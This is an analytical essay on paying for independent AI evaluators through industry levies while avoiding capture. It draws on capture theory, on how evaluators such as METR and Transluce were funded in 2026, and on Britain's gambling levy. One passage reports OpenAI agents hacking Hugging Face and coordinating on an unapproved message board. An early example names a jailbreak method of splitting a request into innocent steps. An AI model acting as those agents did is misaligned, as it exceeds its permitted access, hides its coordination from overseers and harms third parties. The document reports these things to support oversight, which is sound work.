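# Funding independent AI evaluators from industry levies without capture

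## Levies, capture and the path of the money

An industry levy for AI evaluation is a compulsory charge on AI developers that pays for outside experts to test their systems and report the findings. Other industries already fund their own scrutiny in comparable ways. Drug companies pay fees towards the US regulator that reviews their medicines, gambling operators in Britain pay for research on gambling harm, and payments from US tobacco companies under legal settlements support anti-smoking work. Levies are attractive because the companies creating a risk pay for studying it, but those companies may also come to influence the research. Whether they do depends largely on who makes the decisions between the payment of the levy and the publication of the findings.

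### What an evaluator does

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system, or examines a developer's safety practices, and reports the findings. Methods include red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and benchmarking (scoring it on a fixed set of tasks). Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that should refuse to help anyone break into computer networks. Its staff have tried several hundred requests, and the chatbot refused them all. An outside evaluator spends two weeks trying approaches the staff did not think of, such as splitting one request into innocent-looking steps, and finds one that works. The company can now fix the fault before release, and if the evaluator is free to publish, customers and regulators can check that it did.

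*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a company's own tests are not enough. First, developers have a limited understanding of the risks their systems pose to outsiders, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Second, developers compete on speed and market position, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Outside testers from the British and US governments found safety issues before release that the developers then fixed.

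Being outside the company is only part of independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires that evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results, and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power, model access and money. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must last long enough to keep doing so. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the companies that build general-purpose AI currently largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns.

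### Why make the industry pay?

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that evaluate AI probably had no more than a few hundred full-time staff between them. They described the usual sources of income as philanthropy and payments from developers. Philanthropy's clear advantage is that the developer cannot cut it off. Adan and colleagues classified who controlled the resources behind twelve African evaluation projects. They treated grants as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but free computing credits from technology companies as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. But grants run out and donors need not renew them, while evaluators have work for as long as developers keep releasing models.

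Taxes are the obvious alternative to levies. The OECD chapter *Financial resources* reports a 2021 survey of regulators in sectors such as energy, water and transport. Regulators funded from national budgets worried that governments would move their money elsewhere, and about uncertainty in general. Those funded by fees worried about a downturn in the sector they oversaw. The survey gives no evidence that fees bring in more money. Under every arrangement, a majority of regulators said they had had enough money over the previous five years. Those with mixed funding were the most likely to say they had not, at 41 per cent.

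The "polluter pays" principle from environmental policy, that a firm should bear the cost of the damage it causes, also supports charging developers. Kalkar and colleagues apply it to AI, drawing on work by the economist Steven Shavell. They argue that developers should pay for verification because they profit from products that create risks and know more about those risks than anyone else, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing them.

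I find this persuasive as far as it goes, but it does not go all the way to a levy.

The polluter-pays principle supports charging developers but does not specify how. If the levy is based on turnover, a careful developer and a careless one of the same size pay the same, so the levy funds testing without rewarding caution. Companies may also pass the cost on to customers. Until the end of 2021, Belgium's energy regulator got most of its money from surcharges that consumers paid through their gas and electricity suppliers. The principle also does not entitle the polluter to choose the inspector. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could support a much larger body of evaluators, but they find the evidence on alternative payment models too limited to recommend one.

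### Forms of payment

A levy, in the strict sense, is a compulsory charge that a rule imposes on an industry without giving the individual payer a particular service in return. A user fee pays for a regulator's review of the payer's product or for continuing oversight. The OECD survey classes both as fees. Most of the fee-funded regulators charge firms periodically according to revenue or activity, while 19 per cent charge for a specific act, such as processing a licence application. A settlement body is an organisation funded by payments that companies agreed to make to end litigation.

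Under the company-pays model, the examined company chooses and pays its own examiner, as issuers of securities did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A pooled fund combines money from several payers, and its administrator selects, assigns and pays evaluators, so that no company directly pays the evaluator that examines it. The money can come from a levy or from voluntary gifts. A law can also make evaluation compulsory while leaving each company to hire its own evaluator.

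### What counts as capture

Capture is a lasting shift of an overseer's decisions away from the public interest and towards the interests of those it oversees. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* made it famous without using the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A state can give firms money, keep out their rivals, hamper substitute products and fix prices. Voters lose more than the industry gains, but voting on each measure would take too much time and effort, so they leave the matter to representatives with wide discretion.

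Much of Stigler's evidence concerned who gained. He compared the weight limits that 48 US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances (and so had less to fear from trucks), and where the roads were better. Together the three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. The pattern fits the interests of farmers and railways, though Stigler attributed the effect of good roads to the public's concern for its highways.

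Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject the step from effect to purpose. Nearly every rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners will find some. They count a shift as capture only if it comes about "by the intent and action of the industry itself", and they ask anyone alleging it to do the following:

- state a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat;
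- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted with intent to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

If an evaluator that depends on developers' money drops a test for help with cyberattacks, the funding and the decision together do not prove capture, because the test may have been a bad one. To show capture, a critic would have to explain why the test served the public, show that nothing adequate replaced it, and find evidence that pressure from developers led to its removal.

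Carpenter and Moss accept that this demanding standard will miss some real cases of capture, but they think false alarms are more common. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator that by Stigler's account had not admitted one new trunk airline since 1938, they think the industry's causal role is hard to prove. The public interest is just as hard to define. Kwak (2014) points out in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that much of the financial deregulation before 2008 had plausible arguments behind it at the time. In a later essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested judging the public interest by the intent of statutes. The law that sets up an evaluation fund could make this possible by stating the fund's public purpose.

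Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, put this into a simple inequality. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss due to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is weak while

B − K − C ≥ η

and strong once the left side falls below η. With benefits of 100, costs of 40 and a threshold of 10 (invented figures), the public can lose up to 50 to capture and still be better off keeping the regulation. A somewhat compromised evaluator may therefore be better than none. The loss could be large, however, where readers rely on the evaluator's word. Investors trusted the top ratings that agencies gave to securities full of risky mortgages, and might have been warier without them.

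Stigler worried mostly about firms using regulation to shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms weaken rules or their enforcement. Either could happen in AI evaluation. Large developers might favour tests too expensive for small rivals, or the whole industry might favour tests that everyone passes.

Some writers on AI use "capture" more loosely. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluator capture as a structural risk that arises when an evaluator depends for revenue on the companies it evaluates, whether or not anyone intends to influence it. This definition is more useful for designing a fund, because designers can judge exposure to influence from the rules before any money moves. Accusing a particular evaluator of having been captured still requires the evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for.

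### The routes of influence

Dependence on revenue is the most direct route to capture. An evaluator that needs a company's next contract has a reason to please it, especially if the company can switch to another evaluator. Dave and colleagues simulated an AI market in which developers paid the evaluator for extra test submissions and early access. In two runs with language models playing the institutions, the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction widened slightly. Two runs can only suggest a hypothesis, and the effect on market concentration was in the opposite direction in a simpler rule-based version of the simulation.

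Under a compulsory levy, an individual company can't choose to stop paying. Somebody must still set the total, which leaves room for bargaining over the budget. The OECD calls the budget decision a "pinch-point" for undue influence. Companies can exert this influence indirectly. Kwak describes firms supporting legislators, who then pressure agencies through oversight committees.

An evaluator's employee who hopes for a better-paid job at a developer may hesitate to offend it, however the evaluator is funded. Because the field has so few specialists, many evaluation staff will have worked for a developer or will expect to. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for staff who move between evaluators and developers in either direction.

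Evaluators also depend on the payer for information. They need access to the model, often before release and sometimes including its internal workings, and the developer controls that access. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid some findings for fear of losing access to future models. Pooling the money does not remove this risk. Still, reliance on industry information does not prove capture. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that in complex fields, decisions can appear to favour industry even when regulators pursue the public interest, because the regulators must learn from the firms.

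Capture is hardest to observe when it comes through a shared outlook. Kwak's "cultural capture" happens when overseers come to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe that they are serving the public. People more readily adopt the views of those they see as part of their own group, those of higher status, and those they know socially. AI evaluators and developers often have similar training and friends in common. Carpenter and Moss would call the result capture only if companies had deliberately cultivated it, but the companies' intent makes no difference to how weak a test is.

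### From the duty to pay to the next payment

Several decisions lie between the law that creates a levy and the evaluator's finding it pays for, and each gives payers something different to influence.

1. **Duty to pay.** Legislators decide which companies owe money. A company can lobby for an exemption, for a size threshold just above its own, or for a voluntary scheme that it can later leave.

2. **Calculation and collection.** A formula turns revenue, computing power or some other measure into a bill. Payers can argue for a measure that flatters them, under-report it, or pay late. Of the fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey, 43 per cent set their own fee level and another 45 per cent proposed it to somebody else. Self-setting keeps the payers at a distance, though the OECD wants arm's-length oversight of it.

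3. **Approval of budget and targets.** A parliament, ministry or public board fixes what the fund may spend and what it must deliver. If payers negotiate at this point, they can offer money in return for faster reviews or a narrower remit. Governments can interfere too. In 38 per cent of cases the OECD found that fee revenue could go to purposes other than the regulator's budget, which ring-fencing, a legal rule against such diversion, would prevent.

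4. **Choice of overseer.** Someone appoints the people who run the fund. Payers may seek seats, a veto over candidates, or simply appointees who have spent their careers in the industry.

5. **Allocation by a board.** The board divides the money among subjects, say between cyberattacks, harm to children and better testing methods. A payer with influence here can starve an awkward subject without touching a single result.

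6. **Assignment of the evaluator.** The fund administrator matches evaluators to developers. If a developer may choose from a list, or reject names until a lenient one comes up, much of the company-pays problem returns even though the money is pooled.

7. **Publication.** A developer can demand changes to a draft, plead confidentiality or delay the report. It can also test repeatedly in private and release only the best result. Dave and colleagues cite simulations of a public chatbot leaderboard in which testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points, with every individual score honestly measured.

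8. **Renewal of funds.** The levy comes up for review, and payers can press for a lower rate or for its end. Ninety per cent of the regulators in the OECD survey had their budgets decided annually, and the rest for three years or longer. Longer terms leave fewer occasions for retaliation. Evaluators know the date of the next decision in advance, so the prospect of it can affect which tests they propose long before anyone makes a threat.

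## How AI evaluators are paid in 2026

No levy pays for AI evaluation yet. In late 2026, evaluators rely on philanthropy, donations from people who work at AI companies, free use of the models they test, contracts and some government money. A different party can withdraw each kind of support, and some evaluators now publish rules about what they will accept.

### Donations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Nearly all of its income comes from donations. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR's share was $17 million, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. In November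 2025, METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in the coming year (METR, 2025).

METR takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies (those building the most advanced models). The second rule closes a gap in the first, because employees with shares in a successful developer may have a lot of money to donate.

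Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, allows donations from the personal holdings of AI company employees, which METR forbids. Transluce is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them. In 2025, 6 per cent of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing directly from either company.

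Most of the 38 per cent comes from Anthropic employees, and a damaging report on the company could lead many of them to stop giving without anyone organising it. They donate as individuals, however, and some presumably do so because they worry about what their employer is building. The figure may also understate the risk, because Transluce counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave the money. A gift from somebody who had left Anthropic a month earlier with a large shareholding would not count towards the 32 per cent attributed to Anthropic employees.

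Transluce does not let funders control what it publishes or put a subject off limits. Anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one (including through a spouse or dependant), may not take part in evaluations of that developer's systems. With each evaluation, Transluce discloses whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or the employees of either. It includes competitors because an Anthropic employee, for example, could profit from bad news about OpenAI. Transluce may also sell evaluations if both it and the developer disclose the payment, but it had sold none by November 2026.

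METR's conflict policy includes a test that leaves more to judgement. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test, which is to write down in full the potential conflicts of the staff working on a risk assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the account would trust the result materially less. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. METR itself decides what the reasonable outsider would think, which is a weakness of the test.

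### Free computing credits

Developers charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR model access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

A theft in March 2026 showed how large gifts of free model credits can be. Attackers stole a key to METR's account for using public models and ran up a bill on it, which METR (2026) disclosed that August. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that METR was not paying for the credits. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, so an evaluator that refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions is not financially independent.

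Credits raised a harder problem in an inquiry into OpenAI. A large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, investigated the attack and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they spent six days on site at OpenAI and took no payment.

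The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, which three people could hardly read in six days, so the investigators relied on AI for help. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported that they used an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI credits and warned that this could weaken the investigation. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that OpenAI supplied the credits free and that the model the investigators used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

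The money seems a smaller problem than OpenAI's control over access and the investigators' dependence on its model. OpenAI could have kept the investigators out of its offices, which already gave it more power over the inquiry than the credits did. If METR had paid the full price from donations, OpenAI would have earned $400,000 from an investigation of its own failure, and the investigators would still have depended on the same model. A model related to the attackers may share their blind spots. Using a competitor's model might have avoided this, but it would have meant sending OpenAI's internal records to a rival.

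The sum still matters for anyone designing a fund, because it went on one short inquiry and equals 8 per cent of what METR wanted for a year's work on an entire line of research. A fund that forbade free credits would need a much larger budget. A law could instead require developers to give credits to whichever evaluator the fund assigned, so the fund would not have to buy them and developers could not choose to withhold them.

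### Contracts, grants and government money

Some evaluators would rather sell their services. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research wants its field to model itself on larger, well-established industries and argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. An evaluator that charges nothing can grow only as fast as its donors allow, however much work developers create, but charging developers gives it an incentive to keep them as customers.

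Developers also make grants. Anthropic launched a $5 million programme for outside research into how AI affects users' wellbeing, which also gives grantees technical support and access to its models. Grantees build evaluations and publish them as open source. Anthropic says they will work fully independently, although it chose the subject.

METR gets little of its money from governments. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, appears among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Neither body has an AI product to protect, but both answer to governments that may want their countries' AI industries to grow.

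### Anthropic's evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access like an employee's, and can follow a model through training instead of seeing only the finished product. Anthropic has since named three evaluators, and the funding arrangements are not the same for all three.

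The first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Spread evenly, that is $200 million a year from each company, forty times what METR sought for one line of work.

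Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better but says neither exists yet. Accenture also uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale than any other customer.

This is the company-pays model. Accenture's size offers some protection, because it could survive losing the contract when a small non-profit might not. Faculty's staff may be less willing to risk the contract if much of their work comes from it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a finding that frightened those clients could cost it more than Anthropic's fee.

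METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which began in October, gives six METR employees workspace and company equipment. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions. It can still require METR to remove certain sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR takes no money from AI companies, so charities and private donors pay for the staff. AI companies therefore can't threaten METR with a cancelled fee, but the arrangement reverses the polluter-pays principle, because donors are funding the inspection of a company that Gyges describes as a trillion-dollar business.

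Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, and describes what the company looks for in evaluators. They need expertise in frontier models, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. They also need to be independent, which means they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this criterion better than Accenture does. Neither is strictly independent operationally, since an embedded evaluator can't work without the company's systems. Anthropic also wrote the criterion and decides who satisfies it.

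The terms of publication have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw much more information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

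### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, the day of the Accenture announcement, a group of twelve research organisations published an open letter on how embedding should work. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in a personal capacity, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

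- Evaluators are meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. The companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and offer no payment that depends on the findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
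- Companies do not retaliate against unflattering findings, and the funding mechanism gives evaluators confidence that their money will continue.
- Evaluators have access equal to that of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories do not ask companies to stop paying their evaluators. A flat fee owed regardless of the result would satisfy the first condition. Accenture's position is harder to reconcile with that condition because its deployment of Claude Code, the largest, looks like significant other business with Anthropic.

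The demand for secure funding goes further than a ban on tying an evaluator's fee to its findings, because a developer could pay the full fee for a harsh report and then decline to renew the contract. Only funding that the developer can't end would remove that threat, and the AI Evaluator Forum does not specify a source for it.

Several signatories run organisations that could win work if every frontier company had to embed more than one evaluator. That interest is a reason to ask whether smaller or newer evaluators could meet the conditions, though it doesn't make the conditions wrong. The Forum has written a standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, which includes a requirement that evaluators publish a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce designed its policy to comply with the standard.

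### The dispute over indirect dependence

METR's rules bar money directly from a developer or its staff, but not money that an investor in a developer gives through a charity. Two critics argued in autumn 2026 that this gap is wide.

Gyges was responding to Amodei's pledge, which named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. The argument about money concerns Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges calls it the main distributor of non-profit money for AI work. Coefficient Giving supported the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had financed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive,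 Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Gyges puts even more weight on social ties. METR acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there.

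Bak-Coleman extends the argument to the Forum's members in general. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of these. Page Hedley, for example, worked at OpenAI and then at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine BP and Shell in place of the AI companies, with a charity between them and a body that assesses cleaner energy. Few people would call that body independent. Bak-Coleman considers it beside the point that some funders may have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and some former employees may have sold their shares. He is concerned with the structure and whether the public can trust it.

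Evaluators guard against conflicts of interest mostly through their own rules. METR refuses direct payment, raises money from many donors and discloses conflicts that it can't remove. It says independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research. Transluce publishes its funding percentages and keeps people with a financial stake out of the relevant evaluations. These measures deal well with a donor who wants something in return, but they do less about the whole field's reliance on the same few wealthy donors and personal friendships.

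Neither critic bases the case on an example of an evaluator softening or suppressing a finding, so the argument does not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. It does show that evaluators are exposed to influence, though more convincingly for some ties than for others. An investor in Anthropic who wanted to punish METR through the RAND grant would have had to act through two other organisations, each with its own staff and reputation. A friend could influence an evaluator directly, and replacing the RAND money with a levy would not change that.

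*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different doubt about outside oversight. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science is not yet developed enough to support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence about risk to be open, so that safety standards don't have to depend on opaque judgement.

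This answers the critics only indirectly, but it suggests that their objection matters most when a developer has redacted the most informative evidence. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, so shared funders and social ties are a much better reason for doubt than they would be if readers could check the evidence themselves.

### Laws and commitments that create demand

California's SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would require the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations able to test frontier models by 1 January 2028. These organisations are private bodies that a government licenses to assess AI systems. Stan reported in September 2026 that the legislature had passed the bill after the Assembly agreed to amendments on 30 August.

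Certification lets the state control who may call themselves a verifier. It does not by itself change who hires them, so the certifying agency may have to find and remove lenient organisations that developers favour. Public authorities can also choose evaluators themselves. In June 2026 the European Union appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel under its AI Act.

The nearest deadline is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Minimum internal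 standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The White House published the dates on 3 December, which left companies four weeks to find an auditor in a field that had perhaps a few hundred specialists at the start of the year. This shortage should give experienced evaluators more bargaining power, because they have other offers and can insist on the right to publish. It also favours large consultancies, which can supply staff quickly and often already do other business with the companies they would examine.

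## Gambling research under voluntary and compulsory funding

AI evaluators depend mostly on voluntary funding. British research on gambling harm did too until April 2025, when a compulsory levy replaced the industry's donations. Because the same companies have paid for the same kind of work under both systems, Britain is a good place to see what changes when funding becomes compulsory.

### Donations through GambleAware

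Under the old system, the Gambling Commission, Great Britain's regulator, required licensed operators to contribute every year to research, education or treatment. Each operator decided how much to give, chose one or more organisations from the Commission's approved list, and paid them directly. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned treatment, prevention campaigns and research.

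GambleAware began as the Responsible Gambling Trust. *Fair Game* (Cassidy, Loussouarn and Pisac, 2013) traces the Trust's origins to the breakdown in 2012 of an arrangement that had separated raising money, distributing it and setting the research agenda. The Trust took over raising and distributing the money, while an advisory board helped set its research strategy. The Trust's chairman also chaired the Association of British Bookmakers. Donations at the time were about £5 million a year, or 0.033 per cent of what gamblers lost, and the Trust planned to spend 10 per cent of its budget on research.

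Donations later grew quickly. The industry promised to raise them from 0.1 per cent of gross gambling yield (stakes minus winnings paid out) to 1 per cent by 2024. GambleAware received £34.7 million in 2021/22, according to SBC News' *GambleAware lauds Big Four donations but decries inconsistent approach* (2022), and £49.5 million in 2023/24, according to SBC News' *GambleAware receives £49.5m in voluntary donations in 2023/24* (2024). The four largest operators gave 89 per cent of the first sum and 94 per cent of the second, but their individual donations varied widely. In 2022/23 Flutter gave £16.4 million, Entain £15.2 million and bet365 £4.9 million, according to SBC News' *GambleAware* (2023).

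Some other companies gave almost nothing. SBC News' *GambleAware publishes first RET contributions ahead of statutory levy change* (2024) reports that between April and June 2024 one games studio donated £7 and one bookmaker £10, while the largest donation was £40,000. The small donors may have given more later, because donations usually rose towards the end of the financial year in March. That pattern was itself a problem for a charity that had to pay for services. Focus Gaming News' *Gaming operators’ donations to GambleAware increase by 255%* reports that Flutter had given nothing nine months into one year, although it and the other three large operators had pledged £100 million for treatment.

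The source of the money also put off organisations that could have used it. The National Health Service (NHS) announced that it would stop accepting GambleAware's funding because of the charity's links to the industry. GambleAware insisted that it was independent of its donors, but its chief executive, Zoë Osmond, said the NHS's decision showed that voluntary funding could not last.

### The statutory levy

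The Gambling Act 2005 gave ministers the power to impose a levy, but they did not use it until *The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (2025) took effect on 6 April 2025. One of Cassidy and colleagues' interviewees recalled that the industry had fought hard against compulsory funding. While the power went unused, operators had a reason to donate enough to keep ministers from using it.

The rates depend on the type of licence, as the government guidance *Statutory gambling levy* sets out:

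| Licence | Annual levy |
|---|---|
| Online operators; gambling software | 1.1% of gross gambling yield |
| Land-based casinos and betting shops | 0.5% of gross gambling yield |
| Racecourse bookmakers; adult gaming centres; bingo halls | 0.2% of gross gambling yield |
| Family entertainment centres; pool betting; machine suppliers | 0.1% of gross gambling yield |
| Society and local authority lotteries | 0.1% of proceeds kept after prizes and good causes |

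An online casino with a yield of £10 million owes £110,000, and a chain of betting shops with the same yield owes £50,000. The National Lottery is exempt. Ministers chose a rate for each sector, whereas New Zealand's levy formula takes account of how many people seek help for each type of gambling.

The Gambling Commission issues the bills on 1 September, based on the revenue that companies reported for the previous financial year. Companies must pay in full before 1 October. A company that pays late or not at all can lose its licence, unless the cause was an administrative error, according to the Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025). In the first round, the Commission billed companies for income earned abroad, then concluded that the levy covered only customers in Great Britain and promised refunds by the end of February 2026.

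The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. The second round of bills covered the year to March 2026, when gross gambling yield rose by 4.4 per cent to £17.46 billion (Dawson, 2026, *Britain's gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026*). If the mix of gambling stayed the same, that growth would bring the levy to about £125 million.

Half the money goes to treatment, 30 per cent to prevention and 20 per cent to research. NHS England commissions treatment in England, and the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department, leads prevention work there. The Scottish and Welsh governments handle both in their own countries. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees Britain's research councils, runs the research programme.

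A fifth of £120 million is £24 million, more than forty times what the Responsible Gambling Trust planned to spend on research in 2013/14, before allowing for inflation. UKRI's first calls for proposals covered a national coordination centre, research partnerships and rapid reviews of existing evidence. The Gambling Commission receives a small part of the research money for studies related to its duties, and says it has budgeted £2.8 million for them in 2026/27.

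Operators have no say in who receives the money. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport is responsible for levy policy, and a board oversees the system and monitors how the commissioners spend their shares. A second group brings together officials working on research, prevention and treatment. The government promised a role for people with experience of gambling harm, but had not settled the details when it published its guidance in December 2025. The Treasury must jointly approve the spending, though SBC News (2025) reports that the culture department expects the Treasury's involvement to be proportionate, especially after the first year.

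### The changeover

The duty to donate ended on 31 March 2025, but operators did not have to pay their first levy bills until that autumn, and NHS England did not take over commissioning until April 2026. Charities that had relied on donations had to keep operating during the year in between. GambleAware announced in 2025 that it would close by the end of March 2026.

According to GambleAware, the Gambling Commission gave it £33.5 million in 2023/24, partly to stabilise services during the transition to the levy. The money came from regulatory settlements, which operators pay after breaking the rules. SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026) reports that GamCare, the largest British charity treating gambling addiction, built up a £16 million reserve. Smaller charities could hardly build such reserves. In March 2026, days before the new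 system was due to take over, the government invited charities to bid for a "rapidly established" transition fund, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund 'rapidly' set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026).

Permanent funding also arrived in stages. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026), the health minister Sharon Hodgson listed £15.9 million for regional NHS services and up to £20 million for treatment by charities in 2026/27, and up to £30 million for prevention between 2026 and 2028. OHID was still adding recipients to the prevention fund on 6 November 2026, when it named seven more, bringing the total to 40, according to Tupikova (2026) in *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*.

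These delays matter for AI because donors may stop giving once a levy becomes law, reasonably assuming that it will replace their donations. An evaluator with 35 employees and no large reserve could then lose specialists to AI companies before its first levy grant arrived. The law could avoid this by providing start-up money, or by collecting the levy for a year before the old funding ends.

### Influence as researchers described it

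Between 2011 and 2013 Cassidy and colleagues interviewed 109 people who produced, used or paid for gambling research, 67 of them in Britain. The British participants' strongest comments were about the Responsible Gambling Trust. Of the 27 people who discussed it, 18 seriously doubted its independence. Eleven researchers would not consider applying to it, some because they thought its grants were too small and others because they saw a conflict of interest or feared for their reputations.

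Several interviewees described how the influence worked. One researcher recalled that industry representatives on a funding board spoke more forcefully than the academics and warned that if the board backed a certain project, "we might not get the contributions in". Such warnings could stop a project without anyone having to alter a result. The same donations also paid for treatment, so a board member who insisted on the project risked reducing the money available for patients.

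Cassidy and colleagues traced part of the problem to the idea that donations were gifts. Companies that donate money feel entitled to gratitude, or at least to something useful, while companies that pay a tax usually do not. One industry interviewee thought research should provide value for money because operators were paying for it. An academic agreed that a project had to benefit the industry to win funding.

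Passing the money through an intermediary did not always prevent this. Cassidy and Loussouarn had themselves received about £90,000 from a scheme that the Trust's predecessor financed jointly with a public research council. The council administered the grant, and the charity never contacted Loussouarn. Near the end of the project, however, the charity asked Cassidy to submit press releases for approval, and Cassidy refused.

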